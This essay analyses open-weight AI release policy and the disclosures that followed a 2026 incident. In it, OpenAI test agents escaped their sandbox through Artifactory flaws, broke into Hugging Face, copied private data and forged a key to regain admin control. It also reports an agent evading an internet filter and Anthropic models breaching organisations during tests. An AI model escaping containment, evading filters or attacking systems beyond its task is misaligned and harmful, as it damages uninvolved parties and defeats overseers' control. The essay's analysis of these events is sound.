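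Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about hacking is now out of date. Hackers have since used DeepSeek's models in large campaigns, and GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers. That still holds for members of trusted access programmes, but Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion into its own systems with a model several months behind the frontier.

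The test itself is still useful. To judge GLM-5.3, an assessor would compare it with GLM-5.2, with hosted models whose safeguards attackers can sometimes evade, and with a version of GLM-5.3 offered only as a hosted service. The last comparison matters because some of the danger that people attribute to open weights comes from permissive hosting. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks, for example, didn't depend on downloaded weights.

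The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, also used marginal risk when it advised the president on open weights. It wanted to avoid treating open-weight models more strictly than other systems that pose a similar risk. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restrictions, but it didn't rule out future ones. The report recommended measuring the lag between hosted and open-weight models to give the government some warning. But NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had published the dangerous model.

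### Choosing the comparison

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on what assessors compare it with. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other open-weight models and concluded that publishing it would add little risk. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide how close all of them have come to a dangerous level.

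Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to periodically review the cumulative trend as well as the increase from each release. They also favor a lower threshold for concern for an open-weight model than for a hosted one with the same abilities, because a hosted model's other safeguards reduce some of the risk. The amount of testing would depend on how the model compares with the hosted frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below it would need only simple checks. GLM-5.3 would be hard to place in this scheme because it lagged in general cyber skill but came close to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits.

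*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds that keeping weights private delays some people more than others. A government agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal or distil a similar model, or buy access through a reseller, but a volunteer who maintains a small program probably can't. Withholding the weights could therefore delay the volunteer longer than the attackers.

In Commey's model, the ability that a release adds for a particular group after *t* years is

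q × e^(−λt),

where *q* is the model's usefulness to the group and λ is the yearly rate at which the group would otherwise get a substitute. Commey's baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both, then after one year its release has added

e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 for the attackers and e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 for the defenders.

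The defenders gain more because fewer of them would have had a substitute by then. But the release helps opportunistic criminals too, and they gain nearly the model's full value because they have almost no other way to get one like it. Commey finds that hosting, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with few restrictions each come out best under some assumptions, and doesn't conclude that developers should publish.

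The result depends on the difference between the two rates, and both rates are assumptions. The model also treats attackers and defenders as finding substitutes independently. In practice, both can download a rival developer's open-weight model on the day it comes out. If most substitutes arrive that way, withholding weights delays both groups by a similar amount, and publishing them gives defenders less of an advantage.

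### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, when some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published a joint letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter compares open weights with the open-source software that most of the internet now runs on. Its signatories argue that open-weight models make AI cheaper, increase competition and prevent customers from becoming dependent on one provider.

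On security, they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates "single points of failure". They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers can't control or easily trace modified copies. They ask the government to widen access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want targeted measures against unlawful copying through distillation, but no sweeping limits on the technique.

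The list of signatories grew from 25 companies on 24 July, the day it appeared (Lichtenberg, 2026), to 77 a few days later (PPC Land) and 235 by 2 August (Willison). This shows broad support in the industry, but many signatories would profit from the policy. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every new model that creates demand for its chips. Microsoft and Google sell access to open-weight models through their cloud services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

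OpenAI and Google signed even though they sell mostly closed models. Their support would be strong evidence if it went against their interests, but OpenAI's position is unclear. According to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, whose low prices threaten both companies.

CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla deal with attacks directly, so their signatures lend more support to the letter's security claims than those of chipmakers. But they had signed by August, before Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could attack Mozilla's browser and before CrowdStrike's findings about Vapor Panda became public. The letter also contains no data on whether open weights have helped defenders more than attackers.

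### Amodei's response

Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". In his view, stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

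Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the weights are public, and he thinks the worst case may be a secret model that only an army and a security service can use. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. His second concern is that people might use models for hacking or biological attacks, or that models might themselves behave unsafely. To address these risks, he proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed.

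He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but disputed its claims about safety. He thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop, and that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even when everything goes well. The example is less relevant to software, where a developer can sometimes ship a fix within days.

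The letter and Amodei's post differ most on when the government should act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Because developers can't withdraw published weights, waiting for demonstrated harm means accepting whatever harm the first sufficiently dangerous model does. But Amodei doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If its developer couldn't publish the weights, mandatory testing would effectively ban the most capable open-weight models, but not the rest. Anthropic would benefit from that because those models compete most closely with its own.

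The UK AI Security Institute has concentrated on measuring and managing the risk of open-weight models, while acknowledging their benefits.

### Irreversibility and steady access

If a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is, hosting it first keeps more options open, because the developer can publish the weights later but can't recall them once they are out. NTIA's example of weights that can't be recalled is Mixtral, which Mistral distributed through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

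The permanence of published weights also helps defenders, because hosted models can be withdrawn, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos were in June 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the US export controls covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because complying was too complex. A security team that relied on either model for its defences would have lost access to it.

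Many defenders never had access to the strongest hosted models. ORF Middle East reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to about 150 organisations, chosen in consultation with the US government, and that Hugging Face didn't fit the eligible categories. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would be even less likely to get access, so ORF Middle East recommends that most countries base their cyber defence on open-weight models.

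This is a good argument for having some capable open-weight models, but a weaker one for publishing every new model. GLM-5.2 will keep working for anyone who downloaded it, whether or not Z.ai publishes a successor. Both the benefit of a further release to defenders and its risk should be measured against the models already available. A new model may analyse attacks better or find more flaws, but it does little to make defenders' access more reliable.

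### Control and monitoring

A few companies decide what the leading hosted models will do, who may use them and at what price. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open weights let other developers set different rules. Open weights can also reduce the danger of "monoculture", in which many products depend on the same model and fail in the same way, but only if developers use a variety of models. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open-weight models underlie a large share of products, the models' flaws spread to all those products.

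Critics of open weights reply that with less central control, nobody can notice misuse. But most people use the largest open-weight models through a hosting company, so some monitoring is still possible. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these companies to monitor use, and NTIA notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders can reach them.

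Monitoring by hosting companies would catch some of the opportunistic criminals who, in Commey's model, gain most from publication, but not governments or wealthy criminal groups that have their own machines. It would also reduce the privacy that makes open weights attractive, although a company with suitable hardware could still run a model itself.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks providers should restrict hosted models less because they can monitor how people use them. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues for making the best cyber abilities widely available in hosted models and responding quickly to abuse. Saxe expects attackers to mostly avoid services that monitor them. This is only partly true, since hackers used Claude in the September 2025 campaign and in the attack on South Korean financial firms. However, Anthropic was able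 to close the accounts in the first case, which supports his argument for monitoring.

### Does outside scrutiny make models safer?

The letter's signatories expect outside researchers to find and fix weaknesses in open-weight models, as programmers do with open-source software. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, made the same argument in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", and Gilbert replied that when everyone can see a vulnerability, people can also fix it.

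The comparison with software works better for finding problems than for fixing them. A programmer can often read the faulty line of code, correct it and check the result. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single one of them accounts for a jailbreak. Researchers can still learn a lot from the weights, and some methods developed on open-weight models could also protect hosted ones. But if a developer retrains an open-weight model to resist a jailbreak, it cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded, and an attacker can keep using those.

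People who run ordinary software usually want it to be secure, so they install fixes when flaws are found. The user of an open-weight model may be an attacker, and the flaw may be that the model will help with a crime, in which case the user has no reason to install a fix. Public scrutiny is therefore a poor argument for open weights when a safeguard exists to stop the user, though it is a good one when the user and the developer want the same thing.

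Princen's phrase overstates the opposite case. Publishing weights gives attackers more freedom by definition, but it also gives defenders a tool, and whether the total risk rises depends on how well each side uses the weights.

### What can one country's restraint achieve?

An American developer that withholds its weights can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) discusses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Uren takes it to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious users. ORF Middle East argues that American restrictions have moved the frontier of open-weight AI to China without reducing attacks.

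Saxe draws a stronger conclusion, that American companies should publish more capable models. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of AI use in liberal democracies relies on models the Chinese government indirectly controls, and that these models run commands on important servers. He considers this supply-chain risk much greater than the risk of giving attackers better American models. He gives no figures to support the comparison, and a company running downloaded weights can at least isolate them from the internet and test them. But his concern is reasonable, because testing may miss harmful behaviour that a developer has trained a model to show only under rare conditions.

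Saxe is also optimistic about defence, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He argues that they also have a stronger reason to adopt AI, since skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation without it. In an earlier essay, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he warned that restrictions also hamper the start-ups and independent researchers who build defensive tools. Much of his practical advice, such as requiring a second form of identification at login and replacing outdated software, would help against any attacker. But he wrote that "the sky is not falling" on 1 July, before GLM-5.3 and the October attacks, when that was easier to say.

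The leading open-weight developer can buy time by keeping a new model's weights private, though a developer well behind the best open-weight model achieves little by doing so. The argument that restraint is futile assumes that another developer will soon publish an equally capable model. That was not certain in autumn 2026, because other open-weight developers' models were well behind Z.ai's at building exploits. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, attackers might have waited months for a substitute.

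A lasting limit would need international agreement. Amodei admits that his proposed tests would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Saxe expects cooperation on cyber abilities to fail, as he says it has over Taiwan, Iran and climate change. Both could be right, since governments use hacking tools themselves and so have less reason to give them up than to keep terrorists from starting a pandemic.

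### The value of a head start

Even if attackers eventually get a capable open-weight model, defenders can benefit from having a similar hosted model first. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes this argument about the danger of AI systems seizing control. If hosted frontier models stay about six months ahead, people can use them to prepare. The post describes deliberate human misuse as a harder problem.

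A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument works for software. Suppose that a new hosted model enables defenders to find a large set of flaws, and that they fix half of the remaining ones every three months. The share still open after *t* months is

(1/2)^(t/3).

If an open-weight model catches up after four months, about 40% of the flaws are still unfixed, compared with 20% after seven months. Defenders fix about a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, so an extra month of delay lets them fix more flaws early on than later. Faster repairs can substitute for a longer delay. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every six weeks, only 16% would be unfixed after four months, which is less than after seven months at the original speed.

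The calculation leaves out three important problems. Programmers keep writing new flaws, and many users don't install fixes. An attacker also needs only one suitable flaw in a product, so a large reduction in the total can still leave most products open to attack. The table adds each problem to the original calculation separately, again with invented numbers.

| What the calculation measures | After four months | After seven months |
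|---|---|---|
| Flaws still open, with half fixed every three months | 40% | 20% |
| The same, if programmers add 50 new flaws a month for every 1,000 at the start | 53% | 37% |
| Flaws open on the average computer, if a fifth of users never update | 52% | 36% |
| Chance that a product with two flaws at the start still has at least one | 64% | 36% |
| Chance that a product with ten flaws at the start still has at least one | 99% | 89% |

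The last two rows treat the flaws as independent. They suggest that a head start helps most when software is already fairly secure. A product with many flaws stays exposed with or without a head start, although its developers could improve the odds by fixing the most dangerous flaws first.

Fixes also reveal flaws, as GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks showed. Releasing many fixes in a rush gives attackers many clues at once, and a user who updates late may be in more danger after a fix than before it. Commey adds that early access gives selected defenders an exclusive head start only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the lag between two models is four months, it is of little use to a developer who gets access to the better model in the third month.

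### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

In April, Nathan Lambert wrote in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that an open-weight model at the level of Mythos was a harder case for him than earlier scares. By October he was more confident, arguing that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and that its weights had been public for over a month with little public evidence of much change. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump.

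Lambert rightly treats the warnings as predictions that events could prove wrong. However, the comparison between GLM-5.3 and an open-weight Mythos leaves out the head start of nearly five months that defenders had between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. At the invented rate above, about a third of the flaws would still have been open by then, so attackers with Mythos in April would have found about three times as many. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release might mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs had worked.

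A month is also a short time for attackers to plan attacks and for investigators to discover them, and investigators can rarely tell when an attacker has used a private model. GLM-5.3 may not have been a perfect substitute for Mythos, because building exploits is only one part of an attack.

On 30 October, after a month of serious disclosures and intrusions, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it", and that he wasn't a cybersecurity expert. He said he should have defined "fine" and was no longer sure it was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a new period of instability.

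Lambert still rejected the most dramatic warnings, including podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states and writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos", though he found Mowshowitz's account more reasonable overall. He sees a large difference between technology companies having to work much harder on security and public infrastructure failing. By that standard, the events of October fit his revised view better than either the disaster warnings or his original "fine". He isn't a neutral judge, since Interconnects AI signed the July letter, but he published a correction that weakened his own side's argument.

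### What governments have decided

The United States had not restricted the publication of weights by mid-November 2026. Under President Biden, NTIA advised against restrictions and recommended monitoring. CAISI has since done part of that monitoring through its tests.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August officials told American AI companies that the programme wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report relaying American media, says the programme wouldn't cover American open-weight models either, though officials might include them later if their abilities increased sharply. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the White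 House didn't plan to publish the testing framework.

If the reports are right, the government will get early access to closed models but not to open-weight models, even though developers can correct only the closed ones after release. The exemption makes more practical sense for Chinese developers, who might ignore a voluntary American request. CAISI can also test open-weight models once they are public, though by then it is too late to prevent their release.

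The Trump administration has shown more interest in who uses Chinese models than in whether anyone publishes weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* described a plan, which officials were still discussing, to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan would cover Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

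Support for American open weights has been mostly verbal. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role". But the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

The European Union allows developers to publish model weights and gives some who do so lighter duties. Kapoor and colleagues noted in February 2024 that the newly negotiated AI Act partly exempted open models from its requirements. The version adopted later that year doesn't extend this exemption to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A European developer can publish a frontier model's weights, but has to meet the same safety duties as a company that hosts one.

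China's government has evidently allowed publication, since Z.ai, Moonshot and other Chinese developers released capable weights throughout 2026. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a national standards body, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. Tse and colleagues' own framework, a proposal by Concordia AI and Z.ai, goes further and would suspend the release of any model that crossed certain red lines, but it is not government policy.

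## What have companies disclosed when someone else's model was involved?

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, companies were quicker to disclose their own part than to name one another. Hugging Face named GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that had helped it, in its first public notice, but took another 11 days to name the hosted models that had refused. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion when it and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials. Hugging Face had not identified the attacker's model from its own logs. One day after making the connection, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

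### How another company's model gets involved

An attacker may use another company's model as a tool, as Vapor Panda did with DeepSeek. A victim may use one to investigate, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, or may ask one for help and be refused, as Hugging Face was by Claude. An agent may also contact another company's model as an outside service. Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had evaded a filter on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot.

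Different companies hold the evidence in different cases. If a hosted model helps an attacker or refuses a defender, its provider has the requests. The provider of the outside chatbot would have a record of the query, but might not know that an escaped agent had sent it unless OpenAI said so. Z.ai had no record of Hugging Face's investigation because GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own servers. The public knows about GLM-5.2's role only because Hugging Face chose to disclose it.

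Companies' reasons for naming a model also depend on what it did, because naming one that helped gives its developer good publicity, while naming one that attacked or refused is a kind of accusation.

### From the first notice to OpenAI's admission

On 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face named GLM-5.2 but not the models that had refused, which it called "frontier models behind commercial APIs". It said it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't know which model the attacker had used, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents were running on a developer's own models, and the developer had reduced the safeguards.

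OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's technical report gives the date as 17 July.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, but nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The server's name alone could have been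 misleading, since OpenAI might have been another victim, but the matching credentials, account and server name together were hard to explain as coincidence.

OpenAI (2026) published its admission on 21 July, ten days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the later technical report shows that OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answers to connect that activity with the break-in.

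OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its cyber tests two days later. It has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

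In its 21 July statement, OpenAI also said that Hugging Face had investigated with "their own open-source models". Afonin (2026), in *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't mention that hosted commercial models had refused the work. The model Hugging Face used, GLM-5.2, came from Z.ai, so "their own" was also misleading unless it meant only that Hugging Face ran the model itself. OpenAI sells hosted models with similar restrictions, so it had little reason to draw attention to either fact.

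### Which OpenAI models were involved

OpenAI first described the attackers as a combination of models "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which left open whether there were others. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and that the security company Penligent had listed the models' identity among its unanswered questions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't settle the matter when he told Forlini that the company had mentioned two models but had said it was "a combination of different models".

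On 28 July OpenAI said that the "pre-release" model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model it planned to release soon had helped to exploit Hugging Face. This correction mattered commercially because, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported the same day, OpenAI was seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model.

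OpenAI's update was only about upcoming releases, though Forlini took it to mean that none of the models involved had been intended for the public. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. In its August technical report, OpenAI said that two models were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion and attributed most of the activity to the prototype. But one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

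On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI using a third, internal model found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI said this model belonged to the same family as Astra, its next release, but had different later training. OpenAI's account is therefore consistent with the claim that Astra wasn't involved, though a closely related model was involved in the wider incident.

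### JFrog, Modal and the benchmark's maintainers

OpenAI's first statement didn't name the software the agents had escaped through. JFrog identified itself as the software's maker on 27 July, in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), and OpenAI named its product, Artifactory, a day later. By then JFrog had released a fix, protected the customers whose copies it hosted and told the others to upgrade. Waiting for the fix was sensible, because naming the product earlier would have told attackers where to look.

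JFrog wrote that OpenAI had reported the flaws "immediately". This is fair if measured from when OpenAI's staff noticed a flaw, but the agents had sometimes been using it for longer. On 26 June they began exploiting one flaw to get administrator rights, and OpenAI reported it on 6 July. The companies also differed on the number of flaws. OpenAI had mentioned one zero-day in the proxy and JFrog several, as it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted. The August report supports JFrog's count, since it describes separate flaws in how Artifactory renewed login tokens, stored container images and processed Ruby packages.

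Modal, a cloud company, had a stronger complaint. Hugging Face wrote in its technical timeline, published on 27 July, that the agents had abused a sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". Seetharaman, Satter and Cai (2026) of Reuters identified the provider as Modal on 28 July, citing one of its executives and two other sources. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left a program open to anyone on the internet and that the agents hadn't compromised Modal's platform. OpenAI declined to comment specifically on the hack of Modal's customer, according to RTHK (2026).

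Hugging Face changed its wording on 29 July. The version that Schneier later quoted refers to a program "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". The change moved responsibility from the cloud company to its customer. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that on 30 July Hugging Face attributed the program to an unknown third party, which had labelled it CyberGym after a public benchmark. The real CyberGym software doesn't include the exposed entry point. Hugging Face also said that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test.

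In the same edit, Hugging Face softened its description of the five customer datasets that the agents had accessed, saying that their names and files suggested a connection with the benchmarks. noze's article, which summarised the original version, still says that the datasets held the solutions. Dubach argues that such changes are not a sign of failure if the company dates and explains them. However, Forlini wrote that Hugging Face made the Modal edit "quietly", and someone who had read only the original would have had no reason to check it again.

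Breached.Company (2026) acknowledged that most outlets, itself included, had wrongly described a single agent working over a weekend. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The recovered campaign lasted four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face.

### Who was named, and when

| Company or model | Part in the incident | Private notice | Public naming | Later correction |
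|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Analysed the attack | Not stated | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Exact version added on 27 July |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable | Refused much of the analysis | Hugging Face said on 16 July that it was giving the providers feedback | 27 July, by Hugging Face | Replaced an unnamed reference to "frontier models" |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and research prototype | Carried out the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July, by OpenAI; the prototype has no public name | "Pre-release" model became an internal prototype |
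| JFrog's Artifactory | Gave the agents a way onto the internet | OpenAI reported one flaw on 6 July and others later | 27 July, by JFrog, 31 days after agents first gained administrator rights | One zero-day became several |
| Modal | Hosted a customer's exposed program | Modal knew by 28 July | 28 July, by Reuters, 19 days after agents first ran code there | Hugging Face said that Modal's infrastructure wasn't compromised |
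| "Organization 1" | Hosted an account where agents stored files | OpenAI said on 28 July that it was notifying service owners | Still unnamed on 26 August, 48 days after agents first used the account | None |

Hugging Face's first notice referred to "providers", but its later report named models from only one, Anthropic. Other companies' models may also have refused, or the first notice may have been loosely worded. Defenders who read only the later report might conclude that only Claude would have refused.

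"Organization 1" is OpenAI's name for a platform that stores software packages and container images. The agents had found a user's credentials for it in a public archive of leaked text. From 9 to 13 July they used the account to store attack code and stolen data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had affected anything else on the platform.

Leaving this platform unnamed is easier to defend than leaving Artifactory unnamed would have been. Artifactory's customers needed to fix flaws in it, whereas the leaked credentials mainly affected one user, whom OpenAI could warn privately. Modal's experience also shows how quickly people can mistake a company that hosted a victim for one that was hacked. But outsiders can't ask an unnamed platform whether it agrees with OpenAI's account.

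The August report also describes earlier activity at Hugging Face. On 26 May, three months before the report came out, OpenAI's agents found six users' exposed access tokens, created a repository and set up a program there to relay their internet traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion.

### Other disclosures in 2026

OpenAI's admission came ten days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, which was faster than disclosure in some other cases. An AI agent accessed a Medicare portal in June, and the government received a report of it on 10 September, at least 72 days later. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models at three organisations, during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. The earliest of those tests took place at least three months before the disclosure.

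These intervals depend on how the incident was discovered as well as on the developer's willingness to disclose it. OpenAI could admit its part quickly because the victim had already detected the intrusion and published a notice. When the victim notices nothing, the developer has to find the incident in its own records, which may take months. A fairer measure would start when the developer's staff first had good evidence. By that measure, OpenAI took one day in July, though its staff had seen related warnings for weeks.

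Tests by outside companies add another party. Dubach reports that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular as separate from the one at Hugging Face. Meta and Google have also issued statements about tests that Irregular ran. If a tester's agent reaches someone else's system, the tester may have the logs, the developer may know the model best, and the victim may know neither company. Unless the tester and developer agree beforehand who will contact the victim, each may expect the other to do it.

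### How investigators can identify a model

An intrusion's commands and network traffic rarely reveal which model was used. The clearest evidence is usually in the program that runs the agent. This program sends the model a description of the situation, receives the next command and carries it out, so its settings or logs may contain the model's name or the address of the provider's API.

Investigators often can't obtain that program. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox on Modal, but on 16 July it still couldn't name the model, probably because the sandbox only carried out commands while the models ran at OpenAI. Investigators had more success after an attack on nine Mexican government targets. ai-era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* says that the security company Gambit recovered the attacker's own materials and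 could tell from them that one person had used two AI platforms over about seven weeks.

If a victim shares stolen credentials, server addresses or unusual commands from the attack, a provider can also search its customers' requests for them. A match is convincing only if few people could have had the same information. The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents started with were in a public dataset, so another attacker might have had them too. A credential taken from inside Hugging Face's systems would be much stronger evidence.

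An attacker's behaviour usually reveals only that an AI agent was involved, not which model it used. Zero Hunt describes an intrusion in May 2026 in which the attacker copied a database less than an hour after first connecting. The security company Sysdig concluded from the pattern of actions that an AI agent had directed everything after the initial break-in. Hugging Face similarly recognised in July that the attacker's framework resembled a security research tool, but did not know which model was behind it.

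The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison's *10 posts tagged "openai-hugging-face-incident"* (2026), believed that an open-weight model from 2025 could do this kind of hacking in most networks if someone built the right software around it. He gave no test results, but if he is right, investigators also can't infer from an attack's sophistication that a frontier model was responsible.

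Models may have habits, such as a preferred way of naming files or laying out commands. Suppose that investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that a particular model ran an attack. They then find a habit that occurs in 60% of that model's logs and 20% of other models' logs. The chance that they have the right model becomes

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25,

or 25%. The clue is useful, but naming the model would still be wrong three times out of four. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the chance to 50%. Clues from the same log are seldom independent, and distillation makes them less reliable still, because a student model may pick up the habits of the hosted model it learned from.

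Searching a provider's records can't help if the attacker ran an open-weight model privately. If the attacker used a hosting company, that company has the requests, so investigators need to know both the model's name and where it ran.

OpenAI's prototype posed the same difficulty for Hugging Face. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and no other company had records of its requests, so Hugging Face could get an answer only from OpenAI. OpenAI gave one, but a criminal with a private copy of GLM-5.2 would have no reason to.

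### When to name a model

Telling a provider privately needs less evidence than naming its model in public. If the suspicion is wrong, the provider wastes some time searching its records. If it is right, the provider can keep records it would otherwise delete, close the account and look for other victims. A public statement is more useful to people the investigators can't identify, such as other victims who might recognise the same activity, but it does more damage if it is wrong.

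Blaming the wrong model could have been very damaging in the five days before OpenAI's admission. Hugging Face had named only GLM-5.2, and Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July that the company still didn't know what had powered the attack. Dean Ball, a senior OpenAI official, had written on 17 July about the dangers of Chinese open-weight models. According to Afonin, he predicted that people would notice the danger when a self-replicating agent "escaped from a Chinese lab". There is no evidence that Ball knew about his own company's part. Hugging Face was right to say that it didn't know, because many people might then have believed a false report that a Chinese model was responsible. Schneier thinks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

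Naming the right model can still mislead readers. If a criminal in any country downloads GLM-5.2 and attacks a bank with it, a headline about Chinese AI would suggest that Z.ai or China's government was involved. Readers also need to know who ran the model, where it ran and which safeguards were on. OpenAI eventually gave most of this information about GPT-5.6 Sol. Without it, customers might have thought that the version they used, with its normal safeguards, could behave the same way.

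Some disclosed details can help imitators. Criminals could learn from Hugging Face's first notice that GLM-5.2 would analyse working attack code when hosted models wouldn't. The additional harm was probably small, because CAISI published its own findings about the model's weak safeguards the next day. Details of an unfixed flaw are far more useful to an attacker than the name of a model that anyone can download. Hugging Face had closed the agents' way in before it published its first notice, and it waited until 27 July to describe the techniques in detail.

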